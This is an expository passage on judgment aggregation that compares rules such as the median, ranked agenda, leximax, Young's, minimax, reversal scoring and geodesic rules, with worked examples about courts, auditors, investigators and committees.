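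A court might well divide one question into several that overlap, though it would not ask the same question four times. Lawyers could split the question of breach into late delivery, poor quality and missing documents, or ask whether at least one of the conditions for liability holds. Whoever draws up the agenda then influences the result, perhaps unintentionally. The auditors' verdict also depends on the agenda, because if nobody asks them about the conditionals, the remaining majority verdicts are consistent and the group accepts that a theft took place.

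Part of this problem affects every majority-preserving rule. Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, imagines the chair of a central bank's board who wants the board to expect inflation, although two of its three members do not. The chair replaces the question about inflation with two others, whether the economy will grow and whether growth will bring inflation. One member accepts both propositions, another only the first and the third only the second, so majorities accept both and commit the board to expecting inflation. The majority verdicts are consistent on each agenda, so any majority-preserving rule must follow them.

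Dietrich finds that almost all the rules in the literature are open to this kind of manipulation in some form. Independence is necessary to prevent the chair from reversing a verdict by adding or removing other questions. Respecting every consensus, including those that the members' judgments only imply, prevents the chair from reversing what everyone believes. He also shows that only dictatorships satisfy both conditions, unless the agenda has at most two questions or its propositions form a single chain in which each implies the next, such as "prices will rise by at most 1 percent" and "prices will rise by at most 2 percent". Since every reasonable rule is sensitive to the agenda, this sensitivity is not by itself an objection to the median rule. Sensitivity to clones is a more specific objection, because some rules avoid it. One is the rule that returns the whole Condorcet set, since repeating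 a question does not change which verdicts are consistent with each other.

Nehring and Pivato deal with this by making the weights explicit. In their weighted version of the median rule, the penalty for overruling a majority is its margin multiplied by the weight of the question. Including four copies of a question is then the same as giving it a weight of four. They consider equal weights "quite arbitrary" when some questions are premises and others are conclusions. On the bench of eleven, suppose that each premise has weight w and liability has weight 1. The penalty is w for overruling the majority on breach and 3 for overruling the majority on liability, so the defendant wins if w is below 3 and loses if it is above. With very large weights on the premises, the rule becomes premise-based voting.

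Weighting the questions helps when something outside the vote determines the weights. In one of their applications, a group has to adopt a single rule for many kinds of cases, such as a safety regulation for a public swimming pool. Suppose nine members would allow ball games on quiet mornings by 6 to 3 and forbid them on crowded afternoons by 9 to 0. If mornings make up 80 percent of opening hours, the weighted margin is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 9 = 0.6 in favor, and the pool allows ball games. At 70 percent it is −0.6, and the pool bans them. The weights here are frequencies that anyone can check. A court has no similar way to determine how much more a breach should count than liability, and a vote by the judges on the weights would have the same drawback as the vote on methods that Kornhauser and Sager propose. Nehring and Pivato also need further conditions on the agenda to extend their theorem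 to weighted questions.

A second reply is that adding unrelated questions, at least, does not change the result on the original ones. Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic (2016), in *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation*, consider agendas that divide into independent parts, so that any rational position on one part is compatible with any rational position on the other. A rule is *agenda separable* if it always gives the same result whether the group decides the parts together or separately. In their example, a group of people label photographs, and whether they decide that the first shows Paris should not depend on whether they think the second shows the Colosseum. Both the Slater rule and the median rule are separable, so a chair cannot change the verdict on a contract by adding questions about an unrelated case, and a judge cannot influence it by misreporting views about that case.

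Separability does not apply to the auditors' branches, because they all share the question of theft. The median rule accepts the theft for each branch taken alone, by 8 votes to 6, but denies it for four branches together. If the company then sold three of the branches and the auditors dropped the questions about them, the group's verdict would change from denying the theft to accepting it, although no auditor had changed their mind. Lang and colleagues also study a stronger form of separability for parts that overlap. The only rules they know to satisfy it are the ranked agenda rule and the rule that returns the whole Condorcet set. In her introductory course, Slavkovik finds this stronger condition useful when some questions turn out not to need an answer, but less obviously desirable than the simple one. One may also doubt that it is desirable in the auditors' case. If a theft implies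 that someone was dishonest at each of four branches, and most auditors trust every manager and every accountant, then each further branch is some reason to doubt the theft.

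## Upholding the strongest agreement first

The median rule can reject the claim that a theft happened even when every auditor believes it. A group can prevent this by accepting the verdicts with the most votes first. It then rejects a verdict only if that verdict contradicts others with at least as many votes, no matter how many verdicts with fewer votes it rules out.

### The ranked agenda rule

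Under the *ranked agenda rule*, the group lists all propositions on the agenda, negations included, from the most votes to the fewest. It then goes down the list, accepting each proposition that is consistent with those it has already accepted and skipping the rest. For rankings, this is the ranked pairs method that Tideman published in 1987.

Suppose seven judges hear the contract case. Three find the defendant liable, two see only a contract, and two see only a breach. The contract and the breach get five votes each, and "not liable" gets four. The court accepts the contract and the breach, skips "not liable" because it contradicts them, and finds the defendant liable, though only three of the seven judges do.

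The rule can accept one proposition and reject another that has the same supporters. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2014), in *Counting Votes for Aggregating Judgments*, defend this with an example that fits the seven judges. Suppose the four who reject liability are also the only ones who think that a clerk in another case made an error. The court must drop their verdict on liability because it contradicts two verdicts with more votes. Nothing contradicts their verdict on the clerk, so the court has no reason to reject it.

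If several propositions have the same number of votes, the rule tries every order and returns all the positions that result. Slavkovik describes this as forking at each tie. In the earlier example, where the voters split into thirds over a, b, c and d, the group first accepts the unanimous verdict that c is better than d, and can then take the two-thirds majorities in any order. The rule returns four of the five rankings in the Condorcet set, leaving out the one that puts d above c.

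The rule also keeps the largest overruled majority as small as possible. Suppose the largest overruled majority has w votes. The group skipped this majority's verdict because it contradicts verdicts accepted earlier, each with at least w votes. No consistent position can include all of these verdicts, so every consistent position overrules some majority of at least w votes.

### The leximax rule

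The *leximax rule* breaks some of the ties that the ranked agenda rule leaves. It selects the positions that keep the most unanimous verdicts, then, among those, the ones that keep the most verdicts with one dissenter, and so on. In the example with thirds, it returns only the ranking b, c, d, a, which keeps more of the two-thirds majorities than the other three rankings.

Lang and colleagues give an example that can be recast as a contract case with 15 judges. Majorities of 10 to 5 accept the contract, accept the breach and reject liability. Majorities of 9 to 6 also accept that the plaintiff had a contract and lost money, and that the defendant broke the terms and the plaintiff lost money. The ranked agenda rule returns three positions, one for each 10 to 5 verdict that the court could give up. A court that gives up the contract or the breach must also give up one of the two findings about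 lost money. Finding the defendant liable keeps both, so leximax returns only that position.

The ranked agenda rule and leximax agree when no two majorities have the same size, but they treat clones of a question differently. A clone changes nothing under the ranked agenda rule, because the group accepts or skips it along with the original. Leximax counts the clone as a further verdict, as the Slater rule does, so it can break a tie. But no number of clones of a narrow majority can outweigh a larger one. Asking the bench of eleven about the breach four times therefore changes the median rule's verdict but not the verdict of these two rules.

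### Young's rule

*Young's rule* removes as few members as possible so that the majority set of those who remain is consistent, and returns the completions of that set. If there are several ways to do this, it returns the completions for all of them. On the bench of seven, removing one judge who rejects liability is enough. The vote on liability is then tied at 3 to 3, the other two majorities stand, and the court finds the defendant liable. The rule is named after a voting method that H. P. Young published in 1977, which elects the candidate who needs the fewest voters removed to beat or tie with every rival.

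### Meeting both requirements

All three rules satisfy majority preservation. Suppose the majority set is consistent.

- Under the ranked agenda rule, majority verdicts come before all other propositions on the list. They never contradict one another, so the group accepts them all. The tied propositions come next, and since they can come in any order, every completion of the majority set is an outcome and nothing else is.
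- Under leximax, a completion keeps every majority verdict of every size, and any other position loses at least one. On tied questions, all positions keep equally many votes. The outcomes are therefore exactly the completions.
- Under Young's rule, nobody has to leave, so the outcomes are again the completions.

The rules also satisfy the strong form of proposition-wise unanimity. The unanimously accepted propositions are consistent with one another because every member accepts all of them.

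- The ranked agenda rule puts these propositions at the top of the list, and the group accepts them all.
- Leximax first counts unanimous verdicts. Each member's own judgment set keeps all of them, so every outcome must too.
- Under Young's rule, whatever everybody accepts is still unanimous after some people leave. It therefore belongs to the majority set of those who remain, and to each of its completions.

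None of the rules depends on who cast which vote, so they are also anonymous. Respect for unanimity, respect for consistent majorities and equal treatment of members are therefore compatible on every agenda. Everaere and colleagues prove this for leximax, and add that the rule treats all questions alike, since renaming or reordering them changes nothing. They call the result a "possibility theorem", in contrast to the impossibility theorems that assume independence.

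Making the smallest possible change to a profile does not always protect unanimity. Another rule changes as few individual judgments as possible until the majority verdicts are consistent, instead of removing members. In the auditors' case with three branches, accepting the theft means changing at least three judgments, one for each branch. Denying it takes only two, because two auditors can switch from "theft" to "no theft" without contradicting themselves. This rule therefore denies a theft that all three auditors believe happened, whereas Young's rule does not.

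| | Ranked agenda | Leximax | Young | Median | Slater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority preservation | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Proposition-wise unanimity | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| A verdict survives if one more member comes to accept it | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Copying the whole electorate changes nothing | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Reinforcement | no | no | no | yes | no |

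The table lists the results of Lang and colleagues, who compare ten rules. They single out the ranked agenda rule, leximax and the median rule as the only ones for which no other rule satisfies all the same conditions and at least one more.

### Seventeen voters

Lang and colleagues use a profile with 17 voters to show how the rules differ. Suppose the voters are investigators who must agree on the findings of an accident report.

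| Finding | 6 investigators | 4 investigators | 7 investigators | Votes for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator made a mistake | yes | no | yes | 13 to 4 |
| The pump failed and the operator made a mistake | yes | no | no | 6 to 11 |
| The pump failed and the alarm was off | yes | yes | no | 10 to 7 |
| The pump failed and a valve was stuck | yes | yes | no | 10 to 7 |
| The manual was out of date | yes | yes | no | 10 to 7 |

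The majority verdicts are inconsistent. The third and fourth verdicts imply that the pump failed. If the operator also made a mistake, then the second finding must be true, but a majority rejects it.

Under the ranked agenda rule, the group first accepts that the operator made a mistake, with 13 votes, and then accepts the denial of the second finding, with 11. Together, these verdicts imply that the pump did not fail, so the group has to skip the two findings that it did. It then accepts that the manual was out of date. Leximax gives the same result.

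The median rule accepts all five findings, a position with 13 + 6 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 49 votes. The ranked agenda rule's position has 13 + 11 + 7 + 7 + 10 = 48. Accepting everything overrules one majority of 11 to 6, a margin of 5, while the ranked agenda rule overrules two majorities of 10 to 7, with a combined margin of 6. Only the median rule lets the two smaller majorities together defeat the larger one. If the agenda included only one of the two findings with those smaller majorities, the rules would agree. They always agree when the only conflict is among three verdicts with majorities of different sizes, because both then overrule the smallest majority.

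Neither position is clearly right. Eleven of the 17 investigators reject the combination that the median rule accepts, but ten think that the pump failed, which the ranked agenda rule leads the group to deny. That denial depends largely on how the agenda is worded. If the only questions were whether the pump failed, whether the operator made a mistake and whether the manual was out of date, the majority verdicts would be consistent, and every majority-preserving rule would accept all three claims.

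Young's rule does worst here. The majority verdicts become consistent if any three of the ten investigators who blame the pump leave. The remaining 14 are tied at 7 to 7 on three of the findings, and the judgments they still accept by majority imply that the pump did not fail. But the same ten were also the majority who judged the manual out of date, so that question is now tied too. The rule returns two positions, one of which includes the judgment that the manual was not out of date. The group had no need to reopen that question, because it has no logical connection with the rest of the agenda.

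### A family of rules

Nehring and Pivato place the Slater rule, the median rule and leximax in a single family. For any positive number d, an additive majority rule can value each majority at its margin raised to the power d. The group then picks the position with the smallest penalty, which is the total value of the majorities that position overrules. In the investigators' case, three positions are candidates for the smallest penalty.

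| Majorities overruled | Penalty | d near 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one of 11 to 6 | 5ᵈ | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| two of 10 to 7 | 2 × 3ᵈ | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| one of 13 to 4 | 9ᵈ | 1 | 9 | 81 |

When d is close to 0, every majority counts almost equally, so the rule picks from the positions that the Slater rule returns. Here the first and third positions tie under the Slater rule, and a small positive d breaks the tie in favor of the first because 5ᵈ is slightly less than 9ᵈ. With d = 1, the rule is the median rule. As d grows, large majorities count for more, and the second position wins once d exceeds about 1.36.

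In the auditors' case with k branches, one unanimous verdict weighs as much as 3ᵈ two-to-one majorities, so the group affirms the theft if k is less than 3ᵈ.

For a group of fixed size, the power d gives exactly the leximax rule when it is large enough for one majority to outweigh all the slightly smaller ones that could oppose it. With 17 members and five questions, d = 12 is enough, because (17/15)¹² is more than 4, the largest number of smaller majorities that could oppose a unanimous one. With 1,001 members, the same argument requires d to be about 700. No single number works for groups of every size, so Nehring and Pivato allow the value of a margin to be infinite, using a number system in which ordinary arithmetic still holds.

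The choice of d expresses a view about how much an extra vote should count. If d is greater than 1, a vote matters more on questions where the others already agree. Nehring and Pivato find this attractive near unanimity, where a single dissenter breaks it. If d is less than 1, a vote matters more on closely contested questions. They find this less plausible. They don't consider it absurd, though, since one vote there can change which side has the majority.

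Everaere and colleagues ask which position is most likely to be true. This criterion supports the median rule only if errors on different questions are independent, which logical connections between the questions prevent. They therefore assume only that a verdict with more votes is more likely to be true. Several policies are reasonable under this assumption. One can keep as many majority verdicts as possible, as the Slater rule does, make sure to include the most likely verdicts, as leximax does, or avoid the least likely ones, as a *leximin* rule does by looking first at the verdicts with the fewest votes.

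Leximax and leximin coincide if every member answers every question. A proposition with few votes is then the negation of one with many, so rejecting the first is the same as accepting the second. If members may abstain, a proposition and its negation can both have few votes, and the two rules usually give different results.

This argument supports upholding a larger majority over one smaller majority that conflicts with it, but not over an unlimited number of them. If a verdict with 11 votes is only slightly more likely to be true than one with 10, it is hard to see why it should override twenty verdicts with 10 votes each. The case for absolute priority is stronger for unanimous verdicts, because no member of the group could justify overruling them from their own views.

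### What priority costs

Suppose a club of 11 members is deciding whether to buy a boat, whether to buy a van, and which of four trips to organize. It can afford both vehicles only if it cancels all the trips. Three members want both vehicles and no trips. Four want the boat but not the van, and four want the van but not the boat. Within each group of four, every member wants three of the trips, and each leaves out a different one. Each vehicle therefore has a majority of 7 to 4, and each trip has a majority of 6 to 5.

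Under the ranked agenda rule and leximax, the club buys both vehicles and cancels all the trips. Under the median rule, it buys one vehicle and organizes all four trips, because this overrules one majority with a margin of 3 instead of four with margins of 1. If the club had planned forty trips, each supported by 6 votes to 5, it would still cancel them all under the first two rules, because each vehicle has one more vote than each trip.

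Leximax is also unstable when majorities are nearly the same size. If the vehicles and the trips all have equal majorities in a club with a million members, leximax selects one vehicle and four trips, because this upholds five majority verdicts and buying both vehicles upholds only two. If each vehicle gains a single vote, leximax selects both vehicles and no trips. This violates the continuity condition in Nehring and Pivato's characterization of the median rule. With equal majorities, the ranked agenda rule would return all these positions as tied.

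Young's rule has a different defect, which is that its result can change when every member is duplicated, even though the proportions of opinion stay the same. In the club of 11, three members have to leave before the majority verdicts are consistent. They can be three who want the boat, three who want the van, or three who want trips but each leave out a different one. Only the third choice leads the club to buy both vehicles, so buying both ties with not buying both. If an exact copy of each member joins, four departures are enough when the four each leave out a different trip, because each trip is then tied at 9 to 9. Undoing the majority for the boat or the van would take six. The club of 22 therefore buys both vehicles and cancels the trips. Lang and colleagues point out that Young's original voting method already had this problem.

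Like every majority-preserving rule, all three violate independence wherever majority verdicts can conflict. They also violate reinforcement. The example of Eva's committee showed that this is sometimes unavoidable for a group that wants to respect both unanimity and consistent majorities and to treat candidates alike.

### Computing the outcome

With a fixed way of breaking ties, the ranked agenda rule needs only one consistency check per proposition. For rankings these checks are easy, since a computer only has to look for cycles. On other agendas a single check can be as hard as deciding whether a logical formula can be true, which has no known efficient general method. Allowing every way of breaking ties takes more work. In the auditors' case with ten branches, the rule then returns 3¹⁰ = 59,049 positions.

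*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2014) studies how hard it is to find the outcome under quota rules, the premise-based rule and a rule equivalent to the median rule. Quota rules require only counting. *Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation* (2018) studies the problem of deciding whether some outcome contains a given set of answers. One can construct a complete outcome by solving this problem at most about once for each question on the agenda.

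The problem is hard for the class Θ₂ᵖ for all the rules in that paper's comparison, and Θ₂ᵖ-complete for Young's rule, a result the paper credits to Endriss and de Haan (2015). Θ₂ᵖ contains the problems that a computer could solve quickly if it could use an imaginary device for solving NP problems, which are those whose positive answers are easy to check. The number of times it uses the device may grow only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Unless P equals NP, no program can find the outcomes of any of these rules efficiently on all agendas. This matters for programs that combine thousands of connected judgments, but not for a court with three questions.

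### Respect by degrees

*Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) replaces the two requirements with a single score for elections. For each pair of candidates, some share of voters agrees with the final ranking of that pair, and M is the smallest of these shares. The score is 1 if M is at least one half, and M/(1 − M) otherwise.

A score of 1 means the ranking respects every majority, and a score of 0 means it reverses a unanimous preference. In the example with thirds, every ranking overrules some majority of at least two thirds, so the best possible score is (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5. The ranking that puts d above c scores 0.

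Sana and colleagues give a method that achieves the highest possible score on every profile. It deletes majorities from weakest to strongest, removing those of equal size together, until no cycle remains, and then ranks the candidates consistently with the remaining majorities. It runs in O(m²n + m³) time for m candidates and n voters. The ranked agenda rule and leximax achieve the same score on complete rankings, since they also keep the largest overruled majority as small as possible.

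However, the score depends only on the worst case. In the example with thirds, the method deletes all the two-thirds majorities together and keeps only the preference for c over d. It could then return a, c, d, b, which respects two of the six majority verdicts, and still score 0.5. The ranked agenda rule overrules a majority only when that majority contradicts those already accepted.

Sana and colleagues also measured five common voting rules, but not their own method or ranked pairs, on 1,070 Scottish local elections. The Borda count most often had the highest score, even though it violates majority preservation. In one Renfrewshire ward in 2022, it scored 1, while plurality voting and the single transferable vote, the system Scotland uses, both scored 0.44. This means only about 31 percent of voters agreed with how those two systems ordered some pair of candidates.

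These figures are rough, because Scottish voters often rank only as many candidates as there are seats, and the measure counts a voter who ranks neither of two candidates as half agreeing with either order. Still, they suggest that a rule without a guarantee can respect most majorities in practice. A guarantee matters more for a group that cannot predict its members' views or must be able to defend every decision.

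## Whether a consistent majority must always prevail

The Borda count did well in the Scottish elections without guaranteeing respect for majorities, which raises the question of whether a group needs that guarantee. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2015), in *Belief Merging versus Judgment Aggregation*, call it sensible to keep the majority's result whenever no doctrinal paradox occurs. The simple argument for doing so is that contradictions are the only fault of majority voting, but consistent majority verdicts can have other faults.

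### When most members dislike the result

Suppose five flatmates vote on three unconnected questions about their home.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatmate 1 | yes | no | no |
| Flatmate 2 | no | yes | no |
| Flatmate 3 | no | no | yes |
| Flatmates 4 and 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Each question passes by three votes to two, but Flatmates 1, 2 and 3 each disagree with two of the three results. If they care equally about the questions, most of the group would therefore prefer all three decisions reversed. This is Anscombe's paradox, named after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe.

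Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, use this profile to show that majorities on single questions can conflict with majorities on whole packages. They also prove a result that supports the majoritarian: only the majority package could win every vote against another package. Any package that goes against some majority loses to the one that changes just that answer. For example, "no, no, no" beats "yes, yes, yes" but loses by three to two to "yes, no, no", which differs from it only on Question 1. A flatmate who overturned the majority package would therefore have to propose one that loses to some other package.

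This reply assumes that each member considers all the questions equally important. Suppose three people each want one project of their own and mildly oppose the other two. Majorities reject all three projects. But if each person gives their own project a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, all three prefer building everything, which satisfies 0.6 of their concerns, to building nothing, which satisfies 0.4. This example is the most damaging to majority preservation, but a rule that uses only yes-or-no judgments cannot distinguish it from one where people care equally about all three projects and cast the same votes. A group that expects such differences has to ask members how much each question matters to them.

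When the weights are equal, large majorities remove the problem. Baharav and colleagues show that Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the majorities average at least three quarters of the votes, and that if every majority is that large, the majority package beats or ties every other package. According to *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023), Laffond and Lainé also ruled out the paradox for groups in which any two voters differ on less than about 41 percent of the questions.

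When votes are close and opinions scattered, a group can compromise. With equal weights, some package always has at least as many supporters as opponents and follows the majority on more than half of the questions. For the flatmates, "yes, yes, no" is such a package, since four of the five agree with at least two of its answers. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) proposes choosing, among the packages with majority support, the one closest to the majority's answers.

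### Answers that belong together

A consistent majority set can also combine answers that hardly anyone wants to combine. Costantini, Groenland and Endriss (2016), in *Judgment Aggregation under Issue Dependencies*, imagine 23 caterers choosing one dish and one drink for a party. Eleven propose chips and beer, ten propose caviar and champagne, and two propose caviar and beer. Beer has 13 votes and caviar has 12, so following the majority on each item means serving caviar with beer, which only two caterers proposed.

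Costantini and colleagues respond with *binomial rules*, which reward agreement on combinations of answers. One of these rules gives a position one point from each member for every pair of questions on which that member agrees with it. Chips and beer gets 68 points, caviar and champagne 62, and caviar and beer 33. Counting single questions instead gives the median rule, under which caviar and beer wins with 50 points to 48 for chips and beer. Counting only agreement on all questions together gives the *plurality-voter rule*, which returns the most common judgment set.

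Two binomial rules, which combine agreements of all sizes, were tested on TripAdvisor reviews of 1,850 hotels. Each review gave a positive or negative verdict on six features, such as cleanliness and service. The binomial rules chose the same summary as majority voting for 75 and 84 percent of the hotels, but for only 13 and 16 percent of the 31 hotels with the most polarized reviews. For these 31 hotels, majority voting typically accepted half of the features and rejected the others, while the normalized binomial rule usually produced a uniformly good or bad summary.

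Which summary is better depends on how much of it readers want to agree with. On the polarized hotels, majority voting satisfied the most reviewers if they were content to agree with half of the summary or less, and the binomial rules did better if they wanted to agree with nearly all of it. The study measured popularity, so it does not show which summary describes the hotel more accurately. It suggests that the choice of rule matters little unless opinions form opposing clusters.

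The caterers could solve this more simply by voting on whole meals. A group can do this when it knows in advance which answers belong together. Binomial rules are more useful when the group must infer the connections from the votes.

### Limiting the largest disagreement

A compromise may also aim to keep everyone close to the outcome. The *minimax rule* finds, for each rational judgment set, the member who disagrees with it on the most questions. It then returns the set for which this largest disagreement is smallest. Suppose five people judge two unconnected propositions, p and q. Three accept both, one accepts only p, and one accepts neither.

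| Position | Disagreements with the three | With the fourth person | With the fifth person | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, q | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| p, not-q | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| not-p, q | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| not-p, not-q | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The rule returns {p, not-q}. The majority accepts both propositions, and three of the five people hold exactly that view, so the rule violates even block preservation. The outcome would be the same if 300 people accepted both, because it depends only on which positions people hold, regardless of how many hold each.

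In *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation*, Botan, de Haan and colleagues (2021) defend rules of this kind with the example of a student union buying paintings for its office. If most members love pop art, following the majority may leave a few people in a room they detest. Their *maximin property* requires a group to keep the largest disagreement between any member and the group's decision as small as possible, and they point out that no rule with this property can preserve majorities.

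On a single amount, the minimax rule chooses the midpoint between the lowest and highest proposals. The five judges who favored damages of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 9,000 would award 5,000 under it, while majority voting awards the median, 4,000. The minimax rule gives judges a reason to exaggerate. The judge who wants 7,000 can get that amount by asking for 13,000, which would not change the median. Dietrich and List illustrate the median's resistance to extreme judgments with a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which about 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight 1,198. One guess of a million pounds would have left the median almost unchanged but put the midpoint above half a million.

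The minimax rule does block some cruder tactics. Botan and colleagues prove that under any rule with the maximin property, members never gain by abstaining or by submitting the exact opposite of their views.

They also study an *equity property*, which requires a group to minimize the gap between its most and least satisfied members. Their example is a kindergarten teacher who, to avoid envy, may choose toys that no child really likes. The same happens in the contract case if Judges 1 and 3 sit without Judge 2. Judge 1 finds the defendant liable, and Judge 3 finds a breach but no contract. The only equitable outcome is "contract, no breach, not liable", because it differs from each judge's opinion on exactly two questions. It denies the breach, the only point on which the judges agree. Botan and colleagues use the same two opinions as an example but also list "no contract, no breach" as an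 equitable outcome, although it is three answers away from one judge and one answer away from the other.

A group that accepts the equity property must sometimes make everybody worse off to close a gap between members. In one of Botan and colleagues' proofs, a group of two has to prefer a position that both members reject on four questions to a position that one member rejects on one question and the other rejects on three. This is hard to defend unless the group wants to avoid envy itself. The maximin property does not have this consequence.

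### Strength of judgment

Majority voting treats all of a member's judgments alike, even if some would be much harder to give up than others. Dietrich (2011), in *Scoring rules for judgment aggregation*, takes this difference into account with a rule called *reversal scoring*. Each member gives an accepted proposition a score equal to the smallest number of judgments the member would have to reverse to reject it consistently. Rejected propositions score zero. The group adopts the rational judgment set with the highest total score.

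In the contract case, a judge who finds neither a contract nor a breach can accept the contract by reversing one judgment, so "no contract" scores 1. "No breach" also scores 1. Accepting liability requires reversing all three judgments, so "not liable" scores 3. For a judge who finds the defendant liable, each judgment scores 2. Suppose that three of five judges find neither a contract nor a breach, and the other two find the defendant liable.

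| Position | Score from each of the three | Score from each of the two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| contract, breach, liable | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| contract, no breach, not liable | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| no contract, breach, not liable | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| no contract, no breach, not liable | 5 | 0 | 15 |

Reversal scoring returns the two positions in the middle. Both overrule a majority, even though the majority set is consistent and three of the five judges hold it. Both still agree with those three judges on liability, where their scores are highest.

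Dietrich shows that on rankings this rule is the Borda count. To reject "x is better than y", a voter must move y up past x, which takes one reversal for each place y moves. A preference therefore scores more when other alternatives lie between the two. In the earlier profile, three voters rank x above y above z, and two rank y above z above x. The three voters' preferences for x over y score 1 each, or 3 in total. The other two put z between y and x, so their preferences for y over x score 2 each, or 4 in total. The Borda count therefore ranks y above x, even though x is the Condorcet winner.

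This argument depends on how well the scores measure strength. If z dropped out, the two voters' preference would score 1 each and x would beat y, although no voter had changed their mind about x or y. Dietrich himself calls it highly controversial whether strength of preference is a permissible or even meaningful concept, and notes that Condorcet's pairwise voting does not use it. In the contract case, the score of 3 for "not liable" has a clearer meaning, because the judge has two separate grounds for it and would keep it after changing their mind about one. But the score does not measure confidence, because a judge who was almost sure about the contract and unsure about everything else would produce the same scores.

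The case for reversal scoring is therefore stronger where the number of separate grounds matters than where the agenda merely contains many alternatives. Dietrich also defines two other scoring rules, based on the number of ways a person's judgments entail a proposition. They too agree with the Borda count on rankings but can differ from reversal scoring on other agendas, so the Borda count's record in elections does not show which of the three rules a court should use.

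### Counting changes of mind

The median rule and the minimax rule count the questions on which two positions differ, even if one difference forces another. In the contract case, a judge who finds the defendant liable and a judge who finds a contract but no breach differ on both breach and liability, but they disagree about liability only because they disagree about the breach. The *geodesic rule*, which goes back to work by Duddy and Piggins, avoids this double counting.

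A position lies between two others if it contains everything on which they agree. Two positions are neighbors if no third position lies between them, and the distance between any two positions is the fewest steps from neighbor to neighbor needed to get from one to the other. The rule returns the position with the smallest total distance from the members' positions. In the original contract case, Judge 1's opinion is one step from each of the others, which are two steps from each other. Judge 1's opinion therefore has a total distance of 2, and the other two have 3 each, so the rule selects it and the defendant is liable.

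Lang and colleagues give an eleven-voter profile on which the rule departs from a consistent majority. Suppose inspectors decide whether each of three samples, p, q and r, is contaminated, and whether each pair has the same status.

| Inspectors | p | q | r | p and q alike | p and r alike | q and r alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
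| 2 | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| 2 | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The majority verdicts are consistent, and two inspectors hold them. On this agenda, any two different rational positions are neighbors, because no third position shares everything they agree on. The distance between them is therefore always 1, and a position's total distance is the number of inspectors who do not hold it. The second row has a total of 8 and the majority's position has 9, so the rule adopts the second row. It declares p clean and overrules three majorities of six to five.

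The rule corrects double counting but ignores degrees of disagreement. It treats each of the two inspectors who find every sample clean as no further from "all contaminated" than an inspector who doubts only one sample.

### Unanimous verdicts are not safe either

Giving up majority preservation does not guarantee respect for unanimity. Lang and colleagues show that, on some agendas, the minimax, reversal-scoring and geodesic rules each return only positions that reject a proposition everyone accepts.

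Their example for the minimax rule has two voters and five propositions: p, q, r, s, and "all four have the same truth value". One voter accepts p, q, r and s, and the other rejects them all, so both accept the fifth proposition. Suppose the two are partners deciding which of four sections of a bridge to build. One wants to build them all and the other wants to build none, but they agree that it should be all or nothing.

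| Sections built | Disagreements with Partner 1 | Disagreements with Partner 2 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The minimax rule returns the six ways of building exactly two sections. Both partners had ruled out half a bridge, but the rule chooses it because their shared view counts as only one question of five. A group could give that question more weight. If the fifth proposition counted as three questions, building two sections would leave each partner with five disagreements, and the rule would return building all the sections or none. But the group would have to know in advance which question expressed the agreement.

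For reversal scoring, Lang and colleagues use an agenda of 13 propositions. Suppose a charity can fund at most one of three projects, each with four parts. Its three trustees vote on each of the twelve parts and on whether to fund a project. Each trustee supports a different project, so all three want to fund something. Yet reversal scoring selects no project. Funding nothing scores 192 and each project scores 163, because each trustee's opposition to the parts of the other two projects scores so highly. The minimax rule gives the same result, since funding nothing differs from each trustee's view on five questions, while any project differs from two trustees' views on eight.

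The geodesic rule would fund a project here, but it fails if the charity may fund two of the three projects. Two trustees' positions are then no longer neighbors, because funding both of their projects lies between them. Each trustee is one step from "fund nothing" and two steps from either colleague. The total distance is therefore 3 for funding nothing, 4 for funding one project and 5 for funding two, so the rule funds nothing, however many parts each project has.

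These failures do not occur on every agenda. On rankings, the Borda count respects every unanimous preference, because an alternative that all voters place above another also gets more points. The minimax rule does too, because if everyone prefers x to y, swapping the two in a ranking that has y above x brings it closer to every voter's ranking.

A group can give up majority preservation and still preserve unanimous verdicts on every agenda by using the plurality-voter rule. The rule returns only positions that some member holds, and each of these includes whatever everyone accepts. It is anonymous, satisfies block preservation and, like all binomial rules, satisfies reinforcement. In the example of Eva's committee, no rule that preserves majorities and treats the candidates alike can satisfy both reinforcement and respect for unanimity. The plurality-voter rule can, because it appoints one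 of the committees that somebody proposed. However, it ignores agreement between members whose positions are not identical. If 98 people each dissented from a shared view on a different minor point, two people with the same eccentric position would decide everything.

### Protecting minorities

The case for protecting minorities is strongest when the same people keep losing. If a fixed bloc of 60 percent wins on each of ten unconnected questions, the other 40 percent lose all ten, whereas if majorities shift from one question to the next, most people win some and lose others. A group's past votes would show whether it has a fixed majority or shifting ones.

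Even for a permanent minority, the minimax rule is a crude remedy because it ignores the minority's size. Suppose 99 members answer yes to all ten questions and one answers no to all of them. No outcome can keep every member's disagreements below five, so the rule gives the single dissenter five of the ten decisions. A bloc of 40 dissenters would also get five. Dividing the decisions in proportion to numbers would give the bloc of 40 four decisions and the single dissenter none.

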